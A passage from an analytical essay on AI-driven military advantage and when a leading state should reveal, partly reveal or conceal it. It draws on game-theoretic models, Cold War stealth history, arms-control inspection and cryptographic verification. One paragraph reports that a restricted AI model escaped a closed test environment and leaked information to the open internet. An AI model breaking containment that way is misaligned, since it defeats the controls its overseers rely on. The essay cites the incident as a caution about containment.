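That difference in evidence matters for disclosure. Import AI, a newsletter that discussed the research, wrote that the AI race makes war more likely "if people believe in powerful AI". It described a dilemma for people who advise governments. They could teach leaders what such systems may be able to do, or mostly avoid the subject and hope that the systems bring stability when they arrive. Keeping leaders uninformed seems a poor policy, but informing them might make an attack more likely.

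In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect policymakers without concrete evidence to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which may reduce the risk of preventive war. They also doubt that a state could eliminate a rival's AI programme, and find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba, and they think an attack would be especially likely if a rival's leading AI systems were visibly improving themselves at great speed. A convincing demonstration in the middle of development could therefore remove one of their main reasons for optimism.

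Jacob Stokes considers an American attack in *Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He thinks a surprise breakthrough could bring China close to AGI before the United States. If so, he argues, Washington should consider extreme measures even before China has reached AGI, including strikes on the data centres that train and run the Chinese system. Because he only recommends that policymakers consider strikes, his argument is little evidence of how likely they are to order them.

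These views partly concern different actions. Deniable sabotage is easier to imagine between nuclear powers than an air raid, and either could happen without the full-scale war that Burdette and Demelash consider unlikely. An open attack is also easier to imagine against a state that can't retaliate with nuclear weapons, such as Iran, whose nuclear programme the United States bombed in 2025.

### What a strike could hit

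In the valley calculation, the rival fights for the land itself. It could instead attack the AI programme, but a trained model is a file that the leading state can copy and store in several places, so the rival can't be sure that it has found every copy.

The programme is easiest to attack during the model's training. Training needs many chips working together, often for months, so an attacker could bomb the building that houses them, cut its power or corrupt the training run. After training, the attacker could still destroy the computers that run the advisors or the advisors' communications with commanders, but the leading state might replace these much faster than it could train a new model. The attacker could also target the data about the rival and the staff who know how to use the system.

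An attack may therefore delay the advisors without eliminating them. Suppose the two sides divide the valley equally this year, but the leading state will leave the rival only 0.1 a year once its advisors are ready. If sabotage loses the rival 0.05 on average through retaliation and sanctions, a one-year delay isn't worth it because it gains only 0.036, but a two-year delay is, because it gains about 0.068. The difference between delaying a project and eliminating it may help explain why writers disagree about sabotage. Hendrycks and his co-authors can be right that a project is easy to disrupt even if Rendall and colleagues are right to doubt that an attack would eliminate it.

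A rival could also target the supply of chips. A large share of the most advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which China claims as its own. Rendall and colleagues think that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into a war.

Because software is durable, a war over the valley is also less attractive to the rival. A strike is worth 0.4 only if the war settles the matter for good. If the leading state can come back next year with its advisors, the rival expects half the valley's income for one year and only 0.1 a year after that. A strike is then worth 0.05 + 0.09 − 0.1 = 0.04, much less than the 0.19 from peace. But this could also lead the rival to plan a larger war to destroy the leading state's ability to return.

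A careless demonstration would help the rival with either plan. If the leading state invites the rival's officers to question the system in the building where it runs, they will learn the location of a building they could bomb.

### Promises not to use the advantage

The leading state could try to remove the motive for a strike by promising restraint, even if it offers the rival less than half the valley in later years. If the rival gets half this year, it needs about 0.39 a year afterwards for peace to be as good as a strike. If the rival believed the promise, the leading state could keep the remaining 0.61 and average about 0.6, well above the 0.4 it would expect from a war this year.

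*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could make such promises credible. It defines restraint as not threatening the existence of adversaries, even with AI that would make this easy. Patell and Guest present restraint as a way to protect the United States from a damaging war, not as a favour to the adversary. They point out that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to promote stability rather than to win a nuclear war.

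They identify two main difficulties. The power-shift problem is that a state's behaviour today may reveal little about what it will do once it is much stronger, and a penalty that seems large now may seem trivial then. The type-shift problem is that a state's intentions can change, because new leaders take office or the same leaders become more ambitious as their power grows.

A state might first try to prove its good intentions by giving up something it can't recover. But an aggressive state would give up even more to avoid an attack.

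| What the leading state plans to do later | Payoff if the rival attacks now | Payoff if the rival waits | Most it would pay to prevent the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the equal division | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Leave the rival only 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.86 | 0.46 |

An aggressive state would make any payment that a moderate state would. Patell and Guest reach the same conclusion about costs that a state pays in instalments, such as maintaining a base abroad, because the state pays them whether or not it later keeps its promise.

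A public promise, by contrast, damages the state's reputation only if the state breaks it. In the valley, breaking the promise to leave the rival 0.39 would gain the leading state 0.29 a year, so the damage to its reputation would have to outweigh that gain. Patell and Guest doubt that the damage would be so large. American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States benefited, and foreign governments would have little leverage over a state that no longer needed them.

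The United States could create a more concrete penalty by depositing money or other assets with a third party and losing them if it broke its commitment. In the valley, the deposit would have to be worth nearly three years of the whole valley's income. Patell and Guest see several problems. If the third party returns the deposit on a fixed date, an aggressive state can wait until then. A deposit large enough to matter may be politically impossible, and powerful AI could make the state so rich that it no longer cares about the deposit. The state might also take the assets back by force. Their most practical suggestion is to keep a large number of AI chips in another jurisdiction, where the United States could use them remotely but the host could seize or destroy them.

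The most demanding approach is to make the abuse impossible. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into a model specification, the document that defines how an AI system should behave. But training doesn't always make a model follow its specification, and anyone who controls the model can undo some kinds of safety training for little money. Controls built into the chips could limit what a system can do, but the technology may take several more years to develop.

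The rival would also have to verify that the restricted system is the only one, which might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the United States. An advisor poses a further difficulty because the same forecast, such as where the rival's brigades will be next week, can help the leading state stop an invasion or start one. If an AI system helps build its successor, the guarantee also has to carry over to the new system.

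Patell and Guest also consider "active shields", weapons that can fire only in response to aggression. The locks that prevent unauthorised people from firing nuclear weapons are a partial precedent, but they don't stop the military as a whole from using the weapons. An even more speculative idea is a mechanism that would destroy or lock important American assets if it detected an American first strike. Patell and Guest think the United States is currently very unlikely to agree to any of these schemes, and they aren't sure it should.

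Ordinary political measures are easier to adopt but weaker. Diplomats' assurances are easy to give, though regular contact can show that a government's aims haven't changed. The president could appoint officials with a record of respecting other states' sovereignty, but they may leave office. Congress could require the president to consult it before using force, which would make it harder for one person to abandon restraint. The wording would matter. One earlier bill covered only combat operations that involve members of the armed forces and last more than a week, so a quick attack by machines might not have counted. Congress could also end the exceptions that let a president delay telling it about covert action.

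Some of these measures are themselves disclosures. Patell and Guest suggest stricter congressional oversight of secret programmes for AI-derived weapons, but warn that announcing the oversight could signal that such weapons are coming. They think the benefits would probably outweigh the danger, because the announcement would be weak evidence of a decisive advantage. A government also doesn't fully control what its rivals conclude, since a company's public demonstration could alarm them too. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power.

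The case for restraint is stronger when the rival has several doubts. It may be unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the leading state will achieve one, and whether that state would use it aggressively. Suppose the rival would be left with a share of only 0.1 if all three conditions held, and would otherwise keep its equal share. It strikes if it puts the combined probability above about 0.28. If it gives the first condition a probability of 0.7 and the other two 0.8 each, the combined probability is about 0.45, so it strikes. If promises and political measures lower its estimate of aggressive intent to 0.4, the combined probability falls to about 0.22 and it waits.

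A full demonstration undoes much of this. Once the rival is certain that the advantage is possible and will arrive, it doubts only the leading state's intentions, and a 0.4 estimate that they are aggressive is above the threshold for a strike. A leading state that shows its progress too early therefore needs much more convincing restraint than one whose rival is still unsure. Even complete trust in the current government may not be enough, because the rival would still strike if it saw a 30 percent chance that an aggressive government would take over next year.

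Restraint would also be easier to promise if the advantage were temporary, since the leading state would have to hold back only until the rival caught up. If the leading state could dictate terms for two years before the odds became even again, peace would be worth about 0.43 to a rival that received half the valley this year, so the rival would have no reason to strike. But the leading state might be tempted to fight before its advantage ran out, so the rival would still need some assurance for those two years.

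### Making a strike less useful

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for a project at the American research organisation RAND, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. One advantage of resilience is that it requires less trust, since a state can protect its own computers or prepare its own army without believing its opponent's promises.

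In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) develop this approach for the United States, drawing on the measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Their strategy is to make the AI ecosystem more resilient and to develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. They aim to avoid disaster whatever course the race to AGI takes, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

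In the valley, the first part, resilience, would make sabotage less useful. If the leading state keeps copies of its models in several places and can quickly move its work to other data centres, an attack that would have caused a two-year delay might cause only a one-year delay. The rival would then lose more from the attack than it gained. But resilience doesn't remove the rival's fear of what happens when the advisors are ready. If sabotage is no longer useful and a war for the valley is still worth 0.4, the rival may choose the war.

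The second part would help more if the rival adopted it as well. Suppose the rival prepared its army well enough that the leading state's chance of winning rose only to 0.75. If the rival set the terms later, peace would be worth about 0.42 to it, so it would have no reason to strike. If the leading state set the terms, the rival would have to keep that chance below about 0.57, cancelling most of the advantage. A leading state that wants to avoid a war gains some benefit from letting the rival's defences improve, even though this reduces what its own advisors can win.

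Resilience can also fail to keep the peace if it costs too much. Powell describes a second route to war, in which a state fights because deterring its opponent forever would cost more than trying to eliminate the threat. If the rival had to spend 0.15 of the valley's value on defence every year to keep the odds even and hold half the valley, it would be left with 0.35, which is less than the 0.4 a strike would be worth.

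## Showing results while hiding the method

A partial demonstration is an attempt to give a rival evidence of effect without evidence of mechanism. Evidence of effect shows the rival that it would probably lose a war, while evidence of mechanism shows why, and therefore what to change. In the valley, whether the leading state shows anything can depend on separating the two. Suppose that opening the exercise records would lower its chance of winning by 0.15, but a sealed forecast would lower it by only 0.03. If the two sides split the gains from peace equally, the leading state gets 0.65 after opening the records and 0.77 after a forecast that convinces the rival. It would get 0.7 by hiding the advisors and fighting, so it does better than that with the forecast and worse with the records.

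### How convincing a test has to be

A rival that puts the chance of a real advantage at 30 percent gives it odds of 3 to 7, and it concedes once its estimate reaches 60 percent, or odds of 3 to 2. Passing a test multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how often a state with the advantage would pass divided by how often a state without it would. Moving from 3/7 to 3/2 takes a ratio of 3.5, so a state with the advisors must pass at least 3.5 times as often as a state without them. The sealed forecast, with pass rates of 80 and 20 percent, has a ratio of 4 and raises the rival's estimate to about 63 percent.

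This calculation doesn't depend on how the advisors work, so in principle a test can convince a rival without revealing their method. A more skeptical rival requires a more demanding test. The ratio must exceed (d / c) × (1 − q) / q, where q is the rival's initial belief, d is the amount by which the advisors raise the chance of winning, and c is the combined cost of war. A rival that starts at 20 percent needs a ratio above 6, and one that starts at 10 percent needs a ratio above 13.5. If war cost each side 0.2 instead of 0.1, a rival that starts at 30 percent would need a ratio above 1.75.

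A harder test can raise the risk of war. Without a test, the rival makes its low offer and war follows if the advantage is real, which the rival thinks is 30 percent likely. If a state with the advisors passes the test 80 percent of the time and a state without them passes 20 percent of the time, war follows only when the advantage is real and the leading state fails, a 6 percent chance. With a harder test, which those states pass 60 and 10 percent of the time, a pass raises the rival's belief to 72 percent, but the risk of war is 12 percent because a state with the advisors fails more often. The leading state should therefore prefer the easiest test that, if passed, still raises the rival's belief above the threshold.

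### What Washington revealed about stealth

The American stealth programme was a large attempt to advertise an effect while hiding how it worked. Stealth aircraft have shapes and coatings that send little radar energy back to the enemy. In *Selective Disclosure*, a study for a Washington defence think tank, Mahnken (2020) writes that much of the programme leaked or came out in stages. In June 1975 the magazine Aviation Week reported that the Pentagon was funding studies of a fighter that could evade radar. Two secret test aircraft later flew against real Soviet radars, which hardly detected them.

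On 22 August 1980, Defense Secretary Harold Brown announced a new technology that "alters the military balance significantly". He had domestic reasons to do so, because it was an election year and critics were attacking the Carter administration for cancelling the B-1 bomber. The first stealth fighter, the F-117, would also soon need a budget too large to conceal. Brown predicted that the technology would work against Soviet air defences then in development, and William Perry, the Pentagon's research chief, spoke of successful flights by several vehicles, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The magazine's *Statement on Stealth Technology* also includes an admission that countermeasures would come, as they always had.

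The Pentagon did not disclose that it was building an operational aircraft. The F-117 entered service in October 1983, but the public did not see it until November 1988, twelve days before the larger B-2 bomber was shown. For those five years, the Soviet government knew of Brown's claim about what stealth could do but could not test it, and had no official confirmation that a squadron was flying.

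Washington may also have spread false information about the mechanism. According to Green and Long, French intelligence obtained a dossier showing which Western technology Soviet spies wanted, so the Americans could tailor their lies to those targets. In 1986 an air force officer helped catch a Soviet attaché who was seeking information on stealth. A man who helped design the deception for the CIA claims that the Pentagon planted misleading information about stealth aircraft. The evidence for the campaign is thin, and Green and Long call it alleged. But the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986) relayed an Aviation Week report that a Pentagon and CIA disinformation programme covered 15 to 20 projects, including the stealth fighter and bomber.

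A false report about the method makes it harder for an adversary to trust what it steals. But it also gives the adversary a reason to doubt the claim that stealth works, which can weaken the evidence of the result.

In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system for countering stealth, according to an assessment that Green and Long quote. They infer that Washington had revealed enough to make stealth credible without helping Moscow to defeat it. But in *US Stealth Programs and Technology* (1988), a memo on how Soviet specialists used the Western press, the CIA judged that the Soviets "likely have a good understanding of U.S. stealth programs" (quoted in The National Interest's *Desperate for Intel, the Soviets Carefully Read One Western Reporter*). The Soviets had begun their own stealth programme and might already have had a prototype. One journalist, Bill Sweetman, accounted for 40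 percent of the references to Western press reports in Soviet writing on stealth.

Part of how stealth works was never an American secret. The Moscow Times' *Soviet Scientist Unlocked the Secret of Stealth* tells how American engineers found a key theory in a paper by Pyotr Ufimtsev, published in Moscow in 1966. The Americans hid how to turn the theory into an aircraft. A state with better AI advisors could be in a similar position if the research behind them is public but its data and its experience with the advisors are not.

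The Soviet Union may have lacked a counter-system simply because it was slow to develop one. In *Soviet Work on Radar Cross Section Reduction* (1984), the CIA was certain that Moscow had no stealth programme in the 1970s. According to Mahnken's summary of *Soviet Reactions to Stealth* (1985), the CIA expected Soviet air defences to remain vulnerable for at least another decade because of limited sensors, a huge investment in existing equipment and a long development cycle. Even a complete explanation of stealth would not have removed those obstacles by 1988, so the absence of a counter-system is weak evidence that the deception worked.

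American officials had unusually good information about how quickly the Soviet Union could respond from Adolf Tolkachev, an engineer at a Soviet radar design bureau who spied for the United States from 1977 to 1985. The leading state in the valley needs similar information before it decides what to show. Its AI advisors might provide some by forecasting how the rival's army would adapt, but a bad forecast would lead the state to reveal too much.

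Neither Mahnken nor Green and Long show that stealth deterred a Soviet attack. Secrecy added perhaps 10 to 15 percent to the cost of the B-2, and two engineers at its contractors still sold or tried to sell secrets.

### What the Soviet Union spent in response

Mahnken is mainly interested in making an adversary waste money, not in deterring it. In the valley that could backfire, because a rival that spends more on its army also improves its odds. His cases are still useful because a rival's spending is easier to document than its fear.

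The clearest example is a group of fast, high-flying American aircraft projects, most of which the United States never deployed. These projects, which included the XB-70 bomber, led the Soviet Union to develop the MiG-25 interceptor and the SA-5 missile. Both weapons were very expensive and poorly suited to the bombers the Soviet Union actually faced, which were meant to fly in at low altitude. Mahnken relies on a history of the MiG design bureau to link the Soviet weapons to the American projects.

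The United States developed the B-1, a low-flying bomber, in the open. American strategists expected it to draw Soviet money into air defence because Moscow had always spent heavily there. In a 1987 report asking Congress for money, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger claimed that Moscow had invested more than $120 billion in air defence because American bombers could get through. Air defence had already taken about 15 percent of the Soviet military budget for years, and nobody knows how much of the $120 billion Moscow would have spent without the B-1.

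Mahnken gives a more specific figure for stealth, which he takes from the historian Peter Westwick. After the F-117 entered service, the Soviet air-defence budget rose by 8 percent a year to pay for new radars, missiles and interceptors. Cruise missiles and the B-1 were arriving in the same years, so the figure can't establish how much of the increase was due to stealth. For the B-2, Mahnken reports what American officials hoped it would make Moscow spend, but he doesn't report a separate Soviet response.

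The Homing Overlay Experiment is a warning about faked demonstrations. In four tests in 1983 and 1984, the United States tried to hit a missile's warhead with an interceptor. Officials planned to blow up the target if the interceptor passed near it without hitting, so that Soviet observers would see a success. The first three interceptors missed by too much for the deception to work. For the fourth test, officials removed the explosive but lit up the target to make it easier to find, and the interceptor hit it.

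The deception was meant at first to confuse Soviet intelligence and later to make Moscow spend money on missile defence. Mahnken cites Soviet memoirs that describe real alarm about American missile defence, but it was about President Reagan's whole programme, and no figure ties any Soviet spending to the rigged test. He also declines to vouch for the accuracy of his sources. The Pentagon gave up the deception partly because discovery would have damaged belief in American technological superiority.

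Even a slight suspicion of rigging can keep a good test from persuading a rival. Suppose the rival in the valley sees a one-in-twenty chance that a state without the advisors has rigged the sealed forecast and is certain to pass. The pass rate for such a state without the advisors rises from 20 to 24 percent, and the likelihood ratio falls to 3.3. A correct forecast then raises the rival's belief to only about 59 percent, so the rival makes the low offer. The manipulation discount applied to a better strategist would lower the ratio further.

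### Enough to assure, little enough to be safe

Arms inspectors have long struggled to reveal one fact without revealing the facts around it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states seldom agree to limit weapons when an agreement would save both sides money. Fear of cheating doesn't fully explain this, because a state can admit inspectors. In their model, one state may secretly invest in new weapons, and another tries to detect the investment. An investment costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it has not yet succeeded, the other state notices it with probability τ, which is higher when inspectors are present.

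An agreement without inspections can hold only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

Here δ is the weight on the next period, S is what the agreement saves both sides, and G is how much better off a newly armed state would be than one that faces punishment. The left side is the reward a state that cheats can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. The more it can gain, the higher τ has to be. Coe and Vaynman call the minimum τ the transparency requirement.

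Inspectors can raise τ, but they also see things that would help their own government in a war. If they see too much, that government does better by attacking or arming than by keeping the agreement. The security requirement is therefore a maximum on τ, and an agreement is possible only if this maximum is at least as high as the minimum. If inspections revealed nothing of military use, some agreement would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat.

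The same problem can arise in the valley. Suppose the rival's officers question the advisor, and a state with real advisors answers each question correctly 75 percent of the time, while a state without them does so 50 percent of the time. Each correct answer multiplies the odds that the state has real advisors by 1.5. Three correct answers multiply them by about 3.4, just short of the 3.5 that the rival needs, so it takes four. Even a state with real advisors gets all four right only about a third of the time. If each answer lowers the leading state's chance of winning by 0.02, four answers lower it by 0.08, which is less than the 0.1 that the state can give up under an equal split. If each answer lowers it by 0.03, the total is 0.12, and no number of questions can convince the rival while staying within that limit. The leading state would then have to find questions that better distinguish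 strong states from weak ones without leaking more information.

Coe and Vaynman's first example is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden those programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were large enough to hide a weapons project. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq therefore had reason to keep inspectors away even when it had no weapons to hide. Senior American officials mostly took its obstruction as a sign of guilt. Their mistake is a good reason not to infer too much from a government's silence about its AI advisors.

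Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could easily count in the shipyards. They could not agree to limit armies and air forces, which would have required inspections. The British Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen. Washington and Moscow later designed an inspection narrow enough to be safe. Their 1987 treaty banned a class of missiles, and a sensor at a factory could detect whether a departing missile belonged to that class without revealing the technical details of other missiles.

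These cases fit the model closely, though it is hard to tell from the historical record whether states refused inspections because they feared spying or for other reasons. The arms races in these cases account for about 40 percent of all military spending in the past two centuries, but that figure doesn't measure how much spending the trade-off caused.

An AI advisor is easier to verify than a ban in one respect, because a state can prove that it has a capable advisor with one good test, while proving that it has no forbidden missiles means searching everywhere they could be. The difficulty is that the test must measure whether the state would win a war. No sensor can give a yes-or-no answer to that, unlike the question about a physical object that the factory sensor answered.

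In *Proving the Negative*, an August essay for War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) applies the trade-off to AI itself. He imagines an agreement in which the United States and China declare every training run above a certain size. Monitoring is easier because data centres are visible and use a lot of power. But records of chip use could also reveal how fast a country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which facilities do military work. Even a series of brief reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments.

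Daley's answer is a property he calls filterability. He says designers should make the information inspectors need technically separable from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to verify what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced leakage of the other information in six limited tasks, but Daley calls it conjecture that the approach would work against a hostile state.

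He also expects better analysis to make some agreements harder. It helps inspectors detect violations, but it also helps them draw unwanted conclusions from the same data, and a cautious state must allow for what an adversary could infer from stored records years later. For an advisor, the revealing data might include how long it takes to answer or which kinds of question its owner refuses to let it take. A rival with poor advisors today could keep all of this and analyse it once its advisors improved.

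### Technical means for testing an advisor

Engineers and diplomats have several ways to limit what a test reveals.

| Means | What it keeps hidden | What exists in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed, time-stamped forecast | The forecast until the opening, and the model, data and reasoning even afterwards | Standard cryptography, ready for use |
| Test by a trusted third party | Everything but the result that the tester publishes | Organisations that test AI models, but none known to have the trust of two hostile armies |
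| Secure hardware | The model's internal values and the data it processes | Commercial chips that can certify which software they run, with doubtful protection against a state that owns them |
| Proof that a stated model produced an output | The model's internal values and, if its owner wishes, the input | Working research systems, at a much higher computing cost than running the model |

A sender can seal a forecast by posting a short digital fingerprint of it to a public record, which fixes the date. Anyone who has the text can recompute the fingerprint. If there are only a thousand plausible forecasts, the rival could compute the fingerprint of each and find the match, so the sender must add a long random number to the text before computing its fingerprint.

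Secure hardware can help show which system made the forecast. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip, and the chip uses it to sign a statement of which software it has loaded. The rival can check the signature against the manufacturer's public key. But the leading state would have physical access to the chip, and security researchers have extracted keys from several protected processors when they had such access. The rival also has to trust the manufacturer, which is difficult if the manufacturer is from the leading state.

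A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead. The leading state first publishes a fingerprint of its model. After the test, it proves that this exact model produced the forecast, without revealing anything else about the model. This rules out the possibility that human experts wrote the forecast or that the state switched systems at the last minute. The rival still can't tell whether the leading state's army uses that model.

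The leading state's forecast may depend on secret intelligence, so it will want the proof to conceal the model's input, which could expose its sources. But the rival then can't rule out that the input included the rival's own stolen plan and the model merely copied the answer. Testing the model on a surprise emergency on the morning of the exercise would avoid this dilemma if the model received only public facts about it. The test might understate the advisor's strength, though, because the advisor would lack its best information.

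A success is stronger evidence of an advantage when it is harder to fake. If these precautions lowered a weak state's pass rate from 20 to 10 percent while a strong state still passed 80 percent of the time, the likelihood ratio would double to 8. A rival that initially saw a 20 percent chance that the state was strong would then raise its estimate to about 67 percent after a correct forecast, enough to deter it.

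A third party could replace many of these procedures by examining the advisor closely and telling the rival only whether it had passed. Coe and Vaynman point out that this removes the trade-off in principle, but only if both sides trust the tester's ability and impartiality. After the CIA's use of the inspection teams in Iraq, few governments would assume either without proof.

### Disclosure that depends on the other side's promise

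All these methods try to keep the rival from learning anything it could exploit. In the conditional exchange that Clifton proposed for very capable AI systems, however, the rival may learn everything once it has bound itself not to exploit the information. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) formalizes this idea.

Their example resembles the valley one. A country doesn't know whether its neighbour's army is strong or weak, or which of two places is the neighbour's weak point. Attacking the wrong place would hurt the country more than attacking the right one would help it, so it won't attack either without knowing which is weak. If it thinks the neighbour is probably weak, it makes a tough demand, and the two go to war whenever the neighbour is strong. A strong neighbour could prevent the war by letting inspectors assess its army, but the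 inspection would also reveal its weak point.

DiGiovanni and Clifton give each player a device that can read the other players' devices before anyone acts. Each device discloses its player's secret only to players whose devices are set to disclose theirs and carry out the agreed settlement. If a player's device is set differently, the others keep their secrets from that player and punish it. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that the players can then sustain any achievable outcome that gives each of them at least what it could secure against the others' best punishment, including all the efficient ones.

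In earlier models of this kind, players could make conditional commitments but could not verify each other's secrets, so an agreement also had to give each player a reason to report its secret honestly. Verified disclosure removes this requirement, which sometimes makes an efficient agreement impossible.

In the valley, such a device would let the leading state trust the rival's promise to concede 0.72 in return for the exercise records, because the rival could no longer read the records, move its late brigade and then ask for better terms. The leading state would get 0.02 more than it would from war, and the rival would keep 0.28 instead of the 0.1 it could expect from fighting.

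The paper also constructs a computer program that could act as such a device. Two programs that each wait to see whether the other will cooperate could wait forever, so with a small probability ε the program cooperates without checking. A dishonest opponent can exploit this, but with ε at 1 percent, it could gain at most about 2 percent of the largest payoff in the game.

DiGiovanni and Clifton add a safeguard to the idea of copies that examine each other in isolation. The copies would sit in a secure box that deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out anything that a device refused to disclose.

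The theorem describes what would be possible with these abilities, but DiGiovanni and Clifton state that no current human institution or AI system has them. A program's owner also has to prove that the program controls the owner's behaviour. In the valley, the program would have to control the rival's army, because a general who had seen the records could otherwise order the brigade to move. No government is likely to hand over that decision soon. A deposit with a third party, like the one suggested for promises of restraint, might be a weaker substitute.

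### Restricted AI models in 2026

AI companies have begun to publicise the results of models they don't let the public use. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its abilities in computer security. *Claude Mythos*, from the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, describes how the company shared a limited version with Apple, Google, Microsoft and others for defensive work. In one published result, the model found and repaired a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 16 years in FFmpeg, a widely used media library.

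This is a partial demonstration of the model's ability. Any competent programmer can inspect the flaw and the repair without access to the model, and neither reveals how Anthropic trained it. The companies with access include some of Anthropic's competitors, which have little reason to exaggerate what its model can do. Government testers, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, can add to the evidence by publishing scores for a restricted model. An AI advisor can't easily match this kind of demonstration, because outsiders can't confirm before a war that a plan is good, as they can confirm that a repair works.

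Finding a single flaw is also weak evidence of the model's strength, because human experts find old flaws too. Many such finds in a short time would be better evidence, but it would still be uncertain whether they would lead to military power. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, from June 2026, the head of a security company stresses that understanding a vulnerability is far from carrying out an effective operation.

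The restrictions were imperfect. During testing, the model escaped from a closed environment and leaked information to the open internet, which is a bad sign for any scheme that relies on secure containment. Access also widened to more than 150 organisations by June, before the American government ordered it suspended for foreign nationals. The order protects the method, but it also removes foreign users whose reports another government might have trusted more than Anthropic's.

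Anthropic does not officially offer its models in China, so the Chinese government has to judge Mythos largely from published results and other people's accounts. ChinaTalk treats Chinese reactions as an essential part of the story, but commentary doesn't show how Beijing rates its odds in a war, and it is unclear whether Beijing has changed any military plan because of what it has read. Beijing's engineers can examine the FFmpeg repair themselves, but they can learn very little from it about how the United States would fight.

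## Leaving the rival uncertain

A leading state can also decline to prove its advantage, leaving the rival to act on what it suspects. This ambiguity relies on the rival's suspicion, whereas a state that conceals its advantage tries to prevent suspicion, for instance by planting a story that the project has failed. Ambiguity can deter a rival whose belief in the advantage is already above 0.6, the level at which it gives way, but successful concealment leaves the rival willing to risk a war.

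### Deterrence without proof

The rival might suspect an advantage because of new data centres, the published work of the leading state's researchers, or a run of good decisions in earlier crises. If these signs are enough to deter the rival, the leading state can stay silent and avoid leakage. When the rival makes the final offer, the leading state gets 0.7 if it stays silent, 0.67 if it uses a sealed forecast, and 0.55 if it opens the exercise records.

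Ambiguity may also spare the rival a public humiliation. Suppose its ministers count an open surrender as a loss of 0.25. If a public demonstration proves their army's inferiority, they fight even though they are certain of the advantage. Without public proof, they can present the concession at home as a compromise, and the loss is only 0.05. A settlement at 0.7 is then worth 0.25 to them. If they think the advantage is 75 percent likely, the low offer is worth only 0.225, so they concede.

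The leading state rarely knows how strong its rival's suspicion is. If the rival's estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.4 and 0.8, staying silent carries a 50% chance of war. A state without advisors can stay just as silent, so a rival that has seen silent states turn out to have none will be less deterred by the next silence.

### Why armed and unarmed states may both refuse inspection

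In *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, the economists Baliga and Sjöström (2008) study a big power that faces a small one. The small power can invest in advanced weapons, though the investment may fail. Only the small power knows whether it is armed and what type of government it has. Most governments are "normal", but a few are "crazy", which in the model means they might, for example, share their weapons with terrorists. Inspectors can establish without error whether the small power has weapons, but not its type.

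Only the big power knows how much it would gain from attacking. A hawkish big power attacks whether or not the small power has weapons, and a dovish one does not want to attack. An opportunistic one attacks an unarmed state but leaves an armed one alone, unless it becomes convinced that the armed state's government is crazy.

An unarmed state refuses inspection because the result would invite the opportunists to attack. An armed state may also refuse, even though proof of its weapons should deter the opportunists, because the big power may take a voluntary display as a sign of craziness and attack. A crazy government values its weapons more than a normal one does, so it has more to gain from showing them if that prevents an attack. If both armed and unarmed states refuse, others learn nothing from a refusal, and the unravelling that would otherwise expose a silent state never starts. Baliga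 and Sjöström find that full disclosure can also be stable in the same model, so the meaning of silence depends partly on what each side expects of the other.

Ambiguity lowers the chance of an attack in some cases and raises it in others. Suppose the big power's leader belongs to one of four groups, and half of all weapons programmes succeed.

| Leader | Share of possible leaders | Small power known to be armed | Known to be unarmed | Status unknown |
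|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dove | 40% | No attack | No attack | No attack |
| Cautious opportunist | 30% | No attack | Attack | No attack |
| Bold opportunist | 15% | No attack | Attack | Attack |
| Hawk | 15% | Attack | Attack | Attack |

With full disclosure, the chance of an attack is 15 percent if the programme succeeded and 60 percent if it failed, or 37.5 percent on average. With ambiguity, it is 30 percent. Doubt protects an unarmed state from cautious opportunists, but it also leads bold ones to attack an armed state they would have left alone if they had known it was armed. If the shares of cautious and bold opportunists were swapped, ambiguity would raise the chance of an attack to 45 percent.

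The small power's decision to arm also depends on what others can see. With full disclosure it always invests, because a state known to be unarmed is in danger. Ambiguity gives it some protection without weapons, so a normal government invests less often if the weapons are expensive enough. A hawkish or dovish big power therefore never does worse under ambiguity, as it would act the same way with or without inspections. An opportunistic one may prefer inspections even though they encourage the small power to arm. If the weapons are so expensive that a normal government wouldn't build them in full view, the big power gains nothing from ambiguity.

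Baliga and Sjöström then let the big power speak first. In one stable outcome, some opportunists demand inspections while hawks and doves both send a conciliatory message. The small power can relax after that message only if hawks are rare enough compared with doves. Otherwise, it suspects a "false dove".

In the valley, by contrast, the stronger state is the one that keeps quiet, and no inspector could assess an AI advisor without error. But here too, evidence of strength can change what the rival believes about the leading state's intentions. If that state works hard to show that it would win a war, the rival may reasonably wonder whether it plans to start one.

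### Israel and Iraq

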